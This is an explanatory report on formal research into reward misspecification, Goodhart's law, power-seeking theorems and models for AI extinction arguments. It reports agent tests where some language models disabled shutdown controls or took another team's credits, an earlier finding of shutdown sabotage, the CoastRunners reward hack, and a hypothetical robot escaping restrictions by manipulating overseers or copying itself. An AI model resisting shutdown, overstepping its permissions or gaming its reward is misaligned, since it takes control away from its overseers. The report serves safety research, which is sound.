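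The theorem still applies if we consider only near-optimal policies, or only nearly deterministic ones, because these sets also contain solid regions. With a finite list of policies, a useful unhackable proxy always exists if at least two of the policies differ in their visit frequencies. The proof works by gradually changing the true reward until the order of two policies reverses. Just before it reverses, the two policies tie, and a proxy that ranks them as equal does not contradict the true reward.

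Because nearly every imperfect proxy is hackable when random policies are available, the definition cannot separate dangerous proxies from harmless ones. For example, it counts a pair of rewards as equally hackable whether they point in directions one degree apart or 90 degrees apart. If an agent changes its visit frequencies in a random direction, one reward will rise while the other falls only about once in 180 times at one degree, but half the time at 90 degrees.

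Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that their definition is arguably too strict. It counts the possibility of a dishwashing robot neglecting the dishes to solve climate change, which nobody expects training to discover. They suggest that later definitions consider how much true reward is at stake and how likely training is to encounter the policies involved. Laidlaw and colleagues have since proposed a definition that starts from proxies correlated with the true reward.

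### The geometry of following a proxy

Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues (2024), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, use the same visit frequencies to study when optimisation makes the true reward rise and then fall. They treat each policy as a point whose coordinates are its visit frequencies. Together the points form a polytope, a shape with flat sides such as a polygon or a cube, and each corner is a policy with no randomness. Each reward then points in a direction, and the difference between the proxy and the true reward is the angle between their directions. (One first removes any part of a reward that is the same for all policies.)

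In a simple example, an agent moves within a polygon with corners at (−4, 0), (4, 0), (4, 2) and (−4, 6). The proxy reward is y and the true reward is x + y, so their gradients are 45 degrees apart. The agent starts at (0, 1) and always moves in the direction that raises the proxy fastest. It first goes straight up to the sloping upper edge at (0, 4), and the true reward rises from 1 to 4. Following the edge up and to the left still raises the proxy, so the agent continues to the corner at (−4, 6). The proxy rises from 4 to 6, but the true reward falls from 4 to 2.

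Inside the polygon, both rewards rise whenever the angle between them is less than 90 degrees. At an edge the agent has to turn, and moving in the new direction may lower the true reward. If the upper edge sloped the other way and ended at (4, 6), the agent would follow it to the right and the true reward would rise to 10. The outcome therefore depends on the shape of the polytope as well as the angle.

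A polytope with many dimensions has many sides, so the agent may turn repeatedly. As it does, the proxy gained per unit of distance never increases. Karwowski and colleagues base a stopping rule on this. Let θ be the largest angle that developers think possible between the proxy and the true reward. They prove that a move could lower some true reward within this angle exactly when

(gain in proxy)/(distance moved) < sin θ × (length of the proxy vector).

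The rule is to stop just before the first such move. In the polygon, the proxy vector has length 1 and sin 45° is about 0.71, so the threshold is about 0.71. The agent gains 1 unit of proxy per unit of distance on the way up but only about 0.45 along the edge, so the rule stops it at (0, 4), just before the true reward would fall. If the edge sloped the other way, the rule would still stop the agent there, and the agent would miss a rise in true reward from 4 to 10. This happens because the rule uses only the size of the angle between the proxy and the true reward, not which side of the proxy the true reward lies on.

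Karwowski and colleagues ran experiments in small simulated environments, including grids, grids with a cliff, trees, and randomly generated ones with up to 512 states. For each environment, they drew two random reward functions, treated one as the true reward, and made ten proxies by mixing in increasing amounts of the other. They then computed policies for each proxy at increasing levels of optimisation pressure, for example by gradually removing a bonus for random behaviour. They rescaled the true reward so that the worst policy scored 0 and the best scored 1, and measured how far it fell from its peak to its value at full pressure.

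The true reward dropped in 19.3 per cent of 30,400 cases, which Karwowski and colleagues call common but not universal. This figure depends on how the experimenters drew the rewards, so it does not estimate how often real training will fail. It also includes drops of any size. In a follow-up experiment that varied the number of states, the average drop over all runs was less than 3 per cent of the range from worst to best.

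Other follow-up results fit the geometric explanation. Drops tended to be larger at wider angles, and the peak came later when the proxy was closer to the true reward. But the correlation between the angle and the size of the drop was only 0.29. We would expect a weak correlation if the shape of the polytope also matters, though it means a developer could not predict the drop very accurately from the angle alone.

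The stopping rule prevented every drop, but on average it gave up about 10 per cent of the true reward in the random environments and 44 per cent on the grids with a cliff. Most cases had no drop to prevent, so the rule often gave up reward without any benefit. It may still be worth using when a drop would be disastrous. However, the experimenters knew the exact angle between the two rewards because they had written both. A developer who underestimates the angle loses the guarantee, and the drop may be as large as it would have been without the rule.

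A small mistake in a reward function can also do disproportionate damage if it leads the agent to stay in the state where the reward is wrong. In an example from *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025), the proxy is correct except at one state, an instrumental goal that is useful only for reaching a terminal goal. The proxy gives this state one-twentieth of the terminal goal's reward. An agent that goes for the terminal goal must afterwards spend a very long time in a state that gives little reward, so it gets a higher average proxy reward by staying at the instrumental goal forever.

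### How much a designer would have to specify

Karwowski and colleagues' environments are too small to contain a catastrophe. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) considers an agent that knows its environment well enough to find the best possible policy for its proxy. The proxy is consequentialist, meaning it depends only on outcomes, not on how the agent brings them about. In one example, a coding agent manages an energy grid, and its proxy is based partly on the number of outages. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety limits that trigger them. Outages fall, but the risk of a catastrophic blackout rises.

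Marklund and colleagues define a catastrophe partly in terms of the contemporary value, which is the best expected true reward from a policy chosen without any information about the environment or the designer's wishes. A robot with such a policy would probably fall over and do little harm, so the contemporary value is roughly the value of the world before anyone deploys the AI.

The primordial value is the best expected true reward when the agent knows the environment but its goal contains no information about the designer's wishes. A highly capable agent with an arbitrary goal might rearrange the world into something nobody wants. Marklund and colleagues therefore expect the primordial value to be near zero, on a scale where true rewards run from −1 to 1, and far below the contemporary value. This gap is an assumption of the model. They call an expected true reward catastrophic if it is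 below a threshold V† between the two values. This definition doesn't settle whether the model bears on human extinction.

They also define the attainability of an outcome. This is the highest probability with which an agent that knows the environment could bring the outcome about, averaged over the environments that might turn out to be real. Let p be the attainability of the most attainable outcome. Theorem 1 states that if the agent's expected true reward is at least V†, then

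I(r*; r̂) ≥ (1/p) · KL(V† ‖ q).

The left-hand side is the mutual information between the true reward r* and the proxy r̂, which is also a lower bound on the length of any fixed-length message from which the agent could construct the proxy. On the right, q is the primordial value plus half the standard deviation of the true reward that the agent with the uninformed goal obtains. KL is the divergence between two biased coins, one landing heads with probability V† and the other with probability q.

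For V† = 0.5 and q = 0.01, the divergence is

0.5 · log₂(0.5/0.01) + 0.5 · log₂(0.5/0.99),

or about 2.33 bits. If p is one in a million, the designer must supply at least 2.3 million bits, or about 290 kilobytes. If p is one in a trillion, the minimum is about 290 gigabytes. If p is one half, it is less than 5 bits.

When raters choose between two responses, each choice supplies at most one bit of information about what the designer wants, assuming that the pairs themselves reveal nothing about it. Supplying 290 kilobytes, or about 2.3 million bits, would then take at least 2.3 million choices.

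The factor 1/p arises because the designer has to set the objective before anyone knows which outcomes the agent can reach. Suppose each outcome is attainable with probability p. The designer then has to list about 1/p good outcomes, on average, to include an attainable one. The theorem assumes that rewards are independent across outcomes, so knowing that one outcome is good gives no information about the others, and the designer has to supply information about each one separately.

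The value of q matters much less. Lowering it from 0.01 to one in a million raises the divergence only from 2.3 to about 9 bits. The divergence reflects how rare good outcomes are, not how long they take to describe. Marklund and colleagues suggest that the designer of a coding agent might have to specify millions or billions of outcomes at about a terabyte each. A complete description of one outcome may well take a terabyte, but with V† = 0.5, the divergence would reach a terabyte only if q were about 2 to the power of minus 16 trillion.

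The hardest assumption to accept is that rewards are independent across outcomes. Somebody who dislikes a blackout on Monday will also dislike one on Tuesday, so a single instruction can cover a vast number of outcomes. Marklund and colleagues acknowledge this and prove a second version of the theorem, in which outcomes fall into known groups, with the same reward throughout each group and independent rewards between groups. The formula is unchanged, except that p is now the average probability with which a capable agent could reach the most attainable group.

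They argue that grouping is unlikely to help much, because similar outcomes tend to be attainable or unattainable together. In the extreme case, reaching a group is exactly as hard as reaching any one of its members. But if a group contains a million outcomes, each independently attainable with a probability of one in a million, there is about a 63 per cent chance that the agent can reach at least one of them, and the minimum falls from 2.3 million bits to about 4.

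The alarming conclusion therefore depends on how attainable the groups are and how far people's preferences generalise across outcomes. Nobody has measured either for a real system. The theorem gives only a lower bound, so a low minimum would not show that a safe objective is easy to write.

Marklund and colleagues also prove a more hopeful result, which they call Goldilocks' law. The agent starts from a uniform mixture of the best uninformed policies, then maximises λ times the expected proxy reward minus the KL divergence from that mixture. A larger λ therefore means more optimisation pressure. However few bits the designer can supply, some proxy and some positive λ give an expected true reward above the contemporary value. The only substantial condition is that there must be some chance that the starting policies differ in true reward.

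The proof uses a proxy that adds random noise to a small multiple of the true reward. Under light pressure, the noise cancels out on average, while the true reward makes better policies slightly more likely. This is consistent with Kwa and colleagues' theorem about KL penalties, which concerns policies that could exploit a heavy-tailed proxy and does not imply that light pressure always fails. But Goldilocks' law only establishes that a suitable λ exists, not how developers could find it, and the improvement may be tiny. Karwowski and colleagues' stopping rule is more useful in this respect, provided developers have a reliable limit on the angle.

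Like Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, Marklund and colleagues suggest letting people update the proxy as the agent acts. Their information bound does not cover that case, because it assumes the designer supplies the whole objective in advance.

### Comparing the definitions

| Model | What counts as failure | What the main result depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Omitted attributes | True utility eventually falls below any chosen level | Shared resources, trade-offs that get worse, and an omitted attribute that can fall very far |
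| Hackability | The proxy and the true reward rank some pair of policies in opposite orders | The agent's freedom to choose any policy, including random ones |
| Polytope | The true reward is lower at full pressure than at some lower pressure | The angle between the rewards and the shape of the polytope |
| Information bound | The expected true reward at full pressure is below a threshold | Independent rewards, and outcomes or groups that are hard to attain |

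The polytope model most closely matches the usual idea that true reward rises and then falls as optimization pressure increases. It is also the easiest to test, since researchers can measure the true reward at each level of pressure. Hackability usually needs no experiment, because the theorem already settles the question. The information bound most closely matches the worry about highly capable systems, but testing it would require estimates of attainability.

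The definitions can classify the same case differently. Suppose the cleaning robot begins by cleaning each room half the time, for an average true reward of 1.5, and its proxy rewards only cleaning the attic. As optimisation pressure increases, it cleans the attic more often and the other rooms as often as before, so the true reward rises steadily to 2. The pair is hackable, because the robot could have raised its proxy score while neglecting the other rooms. But the true reward never drops, so this is not a failure in Karwowski and colleagues' sense. If 1.5 is the contemporary value, it is not a catastrophe in Marklund and colleagues' sense either, because the threshold cannot be higher than the contemporary value.

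Suppose the robot's battery now holds just enough charge for its original routine, and the attic takes twice as much charge as either of the other rooms. If the robot cleans the attic every time, it has no charge left for anything else. As in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, cleaning of the omitted rooms falls to its minimum, and the true reward drops from 1.5 to 1. Under Karwowski and colleagues' formula, this counts as a drop even though the true reward never rose first. The proxy and the owner's wishes are the same as before, so a developer could not have learned from those two alone whether the proxy was safe to optimise.

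## Instrumental convergence: a theorem and the dispute over what it shows

In the cleaning-robot example, a change to the battery turned a harmless proxy into a harmful one. Researchers who study instrumental convergence try to predict an agent's behaviour from its surroundings without knowing its goal. Instrumental convergence is the claim that many different final goals give agents reason to pursue the same intermediate goals. For example, a program that trades shares and one that searches for new drugs both have a reason to keep running, because neither can achieve anything more once somebody switches it off.

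The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro made the claim in 2008, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom gave it a widely quoted form in 2012. Bostrom argued that certain things, such as resources, would help an agent reach its goal "for a wide range of final goals and a wide range of situations", so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them.

Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares published an early formal version of the argument about resources in 2016. They divided a simple world into regions and gave conditions under which an agent that does not care what happens in one region will still strip it of resources to use in the others. The conclusion follows easily if we assume that the agent doesn't care about the region where people live, but critics doubt that assumption.

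### Power as average success

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, tried to do without any assumption about the goal. Their agent moves between a finite number of states, and a reward function assigns a number to each state. They define power as the ability to achieve a range of goals. To measure the power of a state, one draws many reward functions at random, works out the most reward an agent starting there could collect under each, and averages the results. The exact definition is

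POWER(s) = ((1 − γ)/γ) · E[V*(s) − R(s)],

where V*(s) is the most the agent can collect from state s, R(s) is the reward for s itself, and γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. Subtracting R(s) removes the reward for where the agent already is, since it cannot change that. The fraction in front keeps the total from growing without limit as γ approaches 1.

Suppose each state's reward is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. An agent that is off stays in one state forever, where the average reward is 1/2, so its power is 1/2. An agent that can settle in either of two states picks the better one, which raises its power to 2/3, the average of the larger of two random draws. With three states to choose from, power is 3/4.

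These figures depend on the distribution the rewards are drawn from. If every reward function drawn gave 1 to the off state and 0 to everything else, the off state would have the most power. Turner and colleagues therefore used a counting argument that doesn't rely on any particular distribution.

### Counting the orderings

*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) illustrates the count with a simplified version of Pac-Man. If the player goes left, a ghost kills him. If he goes right, he can end the game at a cherry or an apple. There are six ways to assign any three different values, say 10, 5 and 0, to these three outcomes.

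| Ghost | Cherry | Apple | Best move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 0 | Left |
| 10 | 0 | 5 | Left |
| 5 | 10 | 0 | Right |
| 0 | 10 | 5 | Right |
| 5 | 0 | 10 | Right |
| 0 | 5 | 10 | Right |

Staying alive is best in four of the six cases. One can prove this without listing them. In any assignment where the ghost has the highest value, swapping its value with the cherry's makes the cherry best, and swapping it with the apple's makes the apple best. No two of these swaps give the same result, so at least two assignments favour survival for each one that favours death.

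The proof relies on a symmetry in the environment. The options on the right contain a copy of the option on the left, plus one more. Turner and colleagues prove a general version for an agent choosing between two actions that lead to separate parts of the environment. If the options after the first action contain a relabelled copy of the options after the second, then for any reward function, at least as many of its rearrangements favour the first action as favour the second.

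Exact copies are rare in complicated environments, but the requirement is easier to meet for an agent whose only objective is its long-run average reward. Such an agent tends not to end up in any one state that it can never leave, and being off is usually such a state. If there are 999 other states where the agent could settle, and all 1,000 have different values, the off state is best in only one in a thousand of the ways to assign those values to the states.

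Still, the optimal action is not always the one that leads to more power. Turner and colleagues give an example in which one action leads to a state with power 3/4 and the other to a state with power 2/3. With rewards drawn uniformly, the first action is optimal only a third of the time. It keeps three final outcomes open, but the second action reaches two of them sooner. The result about average reward also covers only where an agent stays, so a robot will tend not to idle forever in the middle of a room but may well pass through it.

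### Agents that are not optimal

No real system finds the best policy in a complicated environment. Power as defined above also gives odd results for agents with limited knowledge. Somebody buying a lottery ticket could follow a policy that picks the winning number, but we would not say they have the power to win.

Turner and Tadepalli show that the count doesn't depend on agents being optimal. They consider any procedure that makes a choice based on a setting, such as a reward function. A procedure is retargetable from one set of outcomes to another if rearranging the setting can redirect its choice from the first set to the second. If n different rearrangements do this for every setting that leads to the first set, and they never produce the same new setting twice, then at least n times as many settings lead to the second set as to the first.

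The video game Montezuma's Revenge shows why ability matters. DQN, an early learning algorithm, explores too little to leave the first room, so no change to the reward will make it fetch a sword from another room. An algorithm that can reach the sword can be sent there by swapping the sword's reward with that of the key in the first room. Turner and Tadepalli speculate that better training methods will generally be more retargetable, and that the tendency to keep options open will therefore strengthen as AI improves.

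The extension also covers procedures that have no goals. One example is a procedure that takes a number from 1 to 6, lets Pac-Man die if the number is 1, and keeps him alive otherwise. It "tends to seek power" in the extension's sense because five of its six settings lead to survival. Bostrom's claim was about agents that choose means to their ends, which this procedure does not do. The extension is more general because it no longer requires the reasoning that was supposed to make powerful agents dangerous.

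### What the count does not measure

Thorstad's *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) develops a critique he began in *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (2024). He separates two parts of Bostrom's statement, that something would be useful for many goals and that many agents will pursue it, and argues that the first does not establish the second. For example, money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. Arguments that AI will cause human extinction need a still stronger premise, that many agents would pursue power far enough to disempower humanity permanently.

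His most important objection concerns the word "most". The number of rearrangements that favour avoiding shutdown is little evidence of how often training will produce an agent that avoids it. As an analogy, suppose someone can help an old lady across the street, rob her, blackmail her or murder her, and values these at 1, −100, −150 and −500. There are 24 ways to assign the four values to the four acts, and 18 of them favour a crime. Adding more crimes to the list would raise that share, but it would not make the person any more likely to have become a criminal.

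Turner and colleagues acknowledge this, noting that some rearrangements may be more likely than others in practice and that designers try to specify good rewards. They also suggest that, without other information, we should expect an arbitrary reward function to favour seeking power. Thorstad's reply is, in effect, that we always have other information, because nobody trains an agent on an arbitrary reward function.

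The count also depends on how we divide up the outcomes. Thorstad imagines replacing the off state with "Dreamland", a network of harmless states that the agent can move around in but never leave. Suppose the harmless option in the Pac-Man example is five states in which the program counts sheep, while the other option still has two outcomes. One of the harmless states is best in five-sevenths of the assignments, so the same theorem predicts that most agents will choose to count sheep. If that prediction is right, developers can remove the danger by building Dreamland. But an intelligent agent might see that all the sheep-counting states are worth about the same, in which case we should not have been counting states.

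A defender can answer that useful goals mostly concern the outside world, where an agent that counts sheep achieves no more than one that is off. A running agent can bring about many different results there, so shutdown is again one option among many. This seems a good answer, but it adds an assumption about what agents care about, and the theorem was attractive because it appeared to hold without one.

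Formal power also differs from the kind of power that people fear. An agent has more formal power whenever it is better placed to achieve its goals, which could include helping people or saving whales. Turner and colleagues only conjecture that optimal agents will gather resources at the expense of others, and they acknowledge that they don't formally understand when seeking power harms other agents.

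In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow uses decision theory to examine agents with randomly chosen desires. He finds biases, including towards choices that leave less to chance and towards keeping the same desires. According to Thorstad, Gallow also finds some preference for keeping options open, but argues that disempowering humans might reduce an agent's options by leaving it fewer others to interact with. *A timing problem for instrumental convergence* disputes that rational agents must preserve their goals, because an agent that drops a goal is not neglecting a goal it still has.

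Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, takes a position between the two sides. He thinks the claim that power is a convergent goal has some truth, but often predicts nothing because no available option gives clearly more power than the others. He expects the claim to be more predictive when an agent has a chance at absolute or nearly absolute power. If so, it would be least useful for predicting the behavior of systems that researchers can safely study.

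None of these criticisms identifies an error in the proofs. The formal version departs from the informal argument in two places. It replaces "likely to be pursued" with "optimal for most rearrangements", and it replaces control over other people with a good position for achieving one's own goals.

### Whether the result carries over to trained agents

The theorem could still be useful if training produced goals in roughly the way the count assumes, but Turner came to doubt that rewards describe the goals of trained systems. Turner and Tadepalli cite his 2022 argument that even a capable training algorithm may produce a network that is not "best understood as optimizing the reward function". Rewards determine how training changes a network, but the trained network may not act to maximize reward in new situations. Turner has also called the focus on optimal policies misleading for thinking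 about alignment.

Krakovna and Kramar (2023) respond in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* by counting only the goals that fit an agent's training. They assume the agent learns some goal consistent with the rewards it received, then faces a choice about shutdown in a situation training did not cover. Many goals fit the training equally well and differ only in the value they give to unfamiliar states.

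If one of these goals favours shutdown, we can swap the value of the off state with that of another unfamiliar state that the agent can revisit repeatedly. The new goal fits the training just as well, because neither state appeared in training. In this model, the agent collects the value of shutdown only once, but after the swap it can collect the high value repeatedly. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 at every step adds up to 10, so the swap makes it better to keep running. For each goal that favours shutdown, there is therefore at least one that favours avoiding it.

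Krakovna and Kramar's argument answers the complaint that the theorem ignores training, but not Thorstad's objection about likelihood. It still gives a goal and its rearranged version similar weight, whereas real training methods find some goals far more easily than others that fit the data too. The rearrangement also requires that shutdown played no part in training. But language models are trained on a lot of text about computers being switched off, and developers can reward them for accepting shutdown.

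Thorstad thinks such models understand enough about morality to avoid the worst goals. He told OpenAI's GPT-4o to imagine it was a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, and asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research. It refused and gave sensible reasons. But a model that describes the right action in conversation may not take it when it has a task to finish.

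### Tests on language-model agents

*Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) tested ten models on seven realistic office and engineering tasks, each with an official procedure and a tempting shortcut. In one task, a cost-control system is about to end a training run, and the agent can either save its work and request an extension or disable the shutdown controls. In a second, it can cover a budget shortfall by taking another team's credits without approval. Each model did eight variants of each task three times, for a total of 1,680 runs. After each run, a program checked the state of the computer to see whether the agent had taken the shortcut.

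The agents took it in 86 runs, or 5.1 per cent. Two Gemini models accounted for 57 of these runs, and Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 never took it. The variants changed one condition at a time.

| Change to the task | Compared with | Effect on shortcut rate (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Official route blocked | Baseline | +15.7 |
| Shortcut permitted | Baseline | +6.2 |
| Rules made vague | Baseline | +4.8 |
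| Success described as critical | Baseline | 0.0 |
| Existential stakes added | Success described as critical | −0.5 |
| Permitted shortcut made useless | Shortcut permitted and useful | −7.6 |

The last row is the best evidence that usefulness matters, because the shortcut was permitted in both conditions. Earlier experiments did not clearly separate usefulness from other causes. In 2025, Schlatter and colleagues reported that models often sabotaged a shutdown mechanism while solving maths problems, but Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues report that a later analysis attributed much of this to ambiguous instructions.

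The results also support Thorstad's point about bank robbery. With the official route blocked, an agent that cared only about finishing the task would take the shortcut every time it found one. The models took it in 37 of 210 runs. In one run with that route blocked, GPT-5.5 reported the remaining budget shortfall and left the task unfinished. Some agents may have missed the shortcut, but many seem to give weight to the rules as well as the task.

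Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues reviewed the transcripts and confirmed 83 cases in which an agent took a shortcut for the sake of the task. In 69 of them, the agent had already opened the relevant policy, or another document that stated the limits, before breaking or bypassing the intended procedure. In a separate follow-up with the two Gemini models, a policy reminder reduced shortcuts in the blocked variant from 13 of 18 runs to 4. The sample is small, but the result suggests that fairly simple changes to the instructions can have a large effect.

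Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues do not claim to have confirmed instrumental convergence. They varied how useful a shortcut was for a given task, while the theorem concerns many goals in one environment. Several of their shortcuts, such as hiding notes for a later session, are also only loosely related to power.

A closer test would keep the environment fixed and vary the goal. In the Pac-Man example, a competent player whose three values are shuffled at random should go right two-thirds of the time. Adding five more kinds of fruit on the right should raise this to seven-eighths. If the rate did not rise, the theorem would predict that player's behaviour poorly. But this test cannot show which goals training produces, because the experimenters assign the goals. Studying that would require training many agents on different rewards, leaving shutdown out of the training, and counting how many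 avoid it. If most accepted shutdown even though avoiding it would let them collect more of what they were trained to seek, this would count against Krakovna and Kramar's account of trained agents.

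## Arguments that may need models too complex to solve

Researchers can test whether an agent accepts shutdown because a failure does little harm. Nobody should test directly whether AI would cause human extinction, and even gathering indirect evidence may require building powerful systems that add to the risk. In *Extinction Risks from AI*, Kovarik, van Merwijk and Mattsson (2024) therefore use theory to ask what a model must contain to be useful. They explain their method with a story about a rocket.

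Alice has built a rocket and is sure it will land on the Moon. Bob thinks it will miss because it points straight at the Moon, which will have moved by the time the rocket gets there. To predict the flight accurately, they might need calculus, which people in their world may not have invented yet. To check Bob's argument, they only need a model that includes the rocket's direction, the Moon's motion, and the time the rocket takes to reach the Moon's original position.

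A flat drawing in which the Moon slides sideways is inaccurate, but it can still help test whether a rocket aimed at the Moon's current position would miss, which a detailed model of the rocket's engine with a stationary Moon cannot do. The three requirements are necessary but not sufficient, because the drawing also needs the Moon's size. The Moon is about 384,000 kilometres away and moves at about 1 kilometre per second, so it would travel about 38,000 kilometres before a rocket flying at 10 kilometres per second arrived. The rocket would miss only because the Moon is less than 3,500 kilometres across.

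### The hypothesis and its premises

Kovarik and colleagues apply this method to the weak version of what they call Extinction-level Goodhart's Law, the hypothesis that virtually any goal, pursued to the extreme, would result in human extinction. They take no position on whether it is true.

The version is weak because it concerns only the limit of extreme optimisation, which real systems may never reach. Someone who thinks AI poses no real danger could therefore accept it. It also allows the dangerous level to differ between goals. Suppose there is an endless list of goals, and the first becomes deadly at level 1, the second at level 2, and so on. Every goal then becomes deadly eventually, but no single level is high enough to make them all deadly. A quantitative version would specify how much optimisation makes each kind of goal dangerous.

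"Virtually any" must allow for exceptions. A program told to switch itself off at once has nothing more to optimise, and optimising a perfect description of human values should not lead to extinction. Kovarik and colleagues deliberately state the hypothesis loosely and leave its formal definition to later work. They then give one argument for it that has four premises and that they consider representative but not new.

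- **A1.** Our attempts to specify what we value will be imperfect, because concepts such as "happiness" and "being alive" are hard to define in terms of physics.
- **A2.** A wrongly specified goal gives an agent a reason to disrupt its surroundings, because it can modify almost anything or take it apart for resources.
- **A3.** Taken to the extreme, this disruption would kill everyone, because people depend on their bodies and their environment. People would also resist disruption that they could survive, which might give the agent a reason to kill them first.
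- **A4.** Restrictions on a sufficiently powerful agent will fail by default, because the world offers many ways around them.

For example, an AI system that has to maximise the number of smiling humans might do best by filling the solar system with microscopic pictures of them (A1). The pictures are harmless in themselves, but making them could require dismantling much of the Earth (A2).

To illustrate A4, Kovarik and colleagues imagine a robot whose owners draw a chalk circle around it and tell it to stay inside. The robot could persuade a person to carry out its plans, upload a copy of itself to a nearby computer, rub out the chalk, or find an unforeseen way to manipulate its overseers. The argument holds if any one of these routes works.

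Kovarik and colleagues doubt that repeatedly updating an agent's goal would be a complete solution. An agent that people keep correcting can be viewed as maximising their long-term approval, and that goal might also go wrong.

### What an informative model needs

Each premise puts a condition on the model. For A1, the things people care about can't be basic elements of the environment. If a model has two actions labelled "help" and "harm", a designer can forbid "harm" and never face the difficulty of specifying values.

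A2 requires an environment where the agent can modify or dismantle almost anything. Gather Town, a virtual meeting space, contains many objects, but they are inert. Kovarik and colleagues also imagine a copy of the whole Earth inside the shooting game *Doom*, with a real person controlling each character. An agent could manipulate these people, but it would gain little from taking apart a world that is mostly fixed.

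A3 requires some outcomes to represent human extinction. A perfect simulation of a distant, uninhabited part of the universe could meet the other three conditions but would fail this one.

A4 requires at least one of the following four features.

- **Other agents or powerful processes that react flexibly.** Skilled human players of the negotiation game *Diplomacy* do this, but the computer-controlled characters in *The Sims* are too inflexible.
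- **The ability to copy oneself.** In *Core War*, programs compete for control of a simulated computer and can make copies of themselves.
- **Restrictions that are part of the environment.** Thought experiments about AI often place the agent's goal somewhere outside the universe, where nothing can tamper with it, and so lack this feature.
- **Effects that the agent's designer did not know about.** Software bugs provide these, provided we count exploiting a bug as a legitimate strategy.

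Two more conditions apply for every argument. First, somebody must have built or chosen the model mainly because it is a reasonably accurate description of what they want to study. The rules of chess accurately model a chess match but not a war between medieval kingdoms. Second, an outstanding team of experts could find a strategy for each goal of interest and prove that it is near-optimal. Some variants of poker meet this condition. A model that fails this second condition may still be useful for experiments, but Kovarik and colleagues consider a model uninformative if it fails any of the others.

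*Extinction Risks from AI* acknowledges that its list of conditions is incomplete. In the comments under a post announcing the paper, one reader objected that literal extinction depends on strange questions, such as whether aliens would trade resources for human minds. Kovarik replied that the conditions would hardly change for a different catastrophe. Another reader proposed a missing condition. An AI system that doesn't care about people might still keep them alive if another powerful AI paid it to, so a model without such incentives could not be used to evaluate A2 or A3.

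### Do the conditions make a model unsolvable?

A gridworld, a simulated world of squares that an agent moves through, shows how the conditions can make a model harder to solve. On a fixed grid of 10 by 10 squares, the agent has 100 possible positions, and a computer can quickly find the best route to any of them. If the agent can also dismantle any square, each square is either intact or dismantled, and the model has 100 × 2¹⁰⁰ possible states, or more than 10³². If we add people who react to the agent, we need a theory of how they react. If the model represents a person as a pattern of smaller parts instead of a square labelled "person", we also have to work out which patterns count as a living person.

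A model with many states can still be easy to solve. Suppose the agent starts in a corner, dismantles every square it enters and earns 1 for each. The best strategy is to go back and forth along the rows until nothing is left. This is easy to prove, because no strategy can dismantle more than one square per step.

Kovarik and colleagues write only that each condition seems to add to the complexity of the model, and that a model that meets all of them may therefore have to be highly complex. They do not define complexity or prove that it has a minimum. They do show by example that no condition is redundant, but a condition can be separate from the others without making the model much harder to solve. They report that experts can solve none of the environments in these examples, but many of the environments are variations on the real world contrived to isolate one condition.

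The suspicion also comes from Kovarik's experience of looking for a simple model in which to study an alignment proposal. Whenever a model was simple enough to analyse, ordinary training on human feedback worked just as well as the proposal. The problems that the proposal was meant to solve appeared only in models too complicated for him to analyse. This may be a general pattern, or somebody else may find a better model. *Formalising Catastrophic Goodhart*, an overview of his posts on the subject, raises the possibility that computer science and machine learning have a blind spot for problems of this kind.

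The solvability condition may also be stricter than a proof requires. Turner and colleagues' counting argument and Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem about omitted attributes both describe where optimisation leads, but proving them doesn't require working out the best strategy. The extinction hypothesis might be provable in the same way, even in a model that nobody can solve. Kovarik and colleagues neither give such a proof nor show that one is impossible, so their conclusion remains a conjecture.

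### The conditions applied to four cases

OpenAI trained an agent to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing game. According to DeepMind (2020), the intended goal was to finish the race as quickly as possible, but the agent also earned rewards for hitting green blocks along the course. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions* reports that the agent found a lagoon where it could circle and knock over three targets each time they reappeared. It caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way, but scored 20 per cent more on average than human players.

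The table below uses the conditions to compare CoastRunners with a simple gridworld, Marklund and colleagues' information bound and the real world. Kovarik and colleagues made only the judgements about the real world, and those about extinction and unforeseen tactics in CoastRunners. The other judgements are this report's.

| Condition | Simple gridworld | CoastRunners | Information bound | Real world |
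|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human concepts are not basic elements | No | Partly: the score does not define a proper race, but human welfare plays no role | No: every outcome comes with a true reward | Yes |
| The agent can dismantle almost anything | No | No | No: outcomes have no parts | Yes |
| Extinction is a possible outcome | Only if a designer labels a square that way | No: at most, the captain dies | Only if a reader interprets a low reward that way | Yes |
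| The agent can bypass restrictions | Usually no | To a limited degree, through unforeseen tactics | Arguably, since the designer sets the objective without knowing the environment | Yes |
| The designers aimed for accuracy about the risk | No | No | Partly | Yes |
| Experts could solve it | Yes | Doubtful | In a special case | No |

The information bound is the hardest to classify. Marklund and colleagues wanted to describe a risk in clear mathematical terms so that people could judge how seriously to take it, and their model includes catastrophes. But in the special case they use to explain the theorem, they label every outcome and every policy only as safe or unsafe, and assume that a policy chosen at random is more likely to be safe than an outcome chosen at random.

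Suppose half of all policies are safe but only 1 per cent of outcomes are. An agent that acts at random then reaches a safe outcome half the time, while a capable agent with an arbitrary goal does so only 1 per cent of the time. This assumption replaces A2 and A3. We can use the model to work out how much a designer would have to specify if arbitrary goals are dangerous, but not to find out whether they are.

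The same criticism applies to models with reassuring results. A gridworld in which the agent leaves everyone alive is no evidence of safety if its designer never gave the agent anything to gain by harming them.

### Testing the premises separately

Alice and Bob can measure the Moon's speed with a telescope and the rocket's speed in a test flight, so they do not need one model for everything. Kovarik and colleagues accept that the question of AI risk may also split into independent parts, each simple enough to model.

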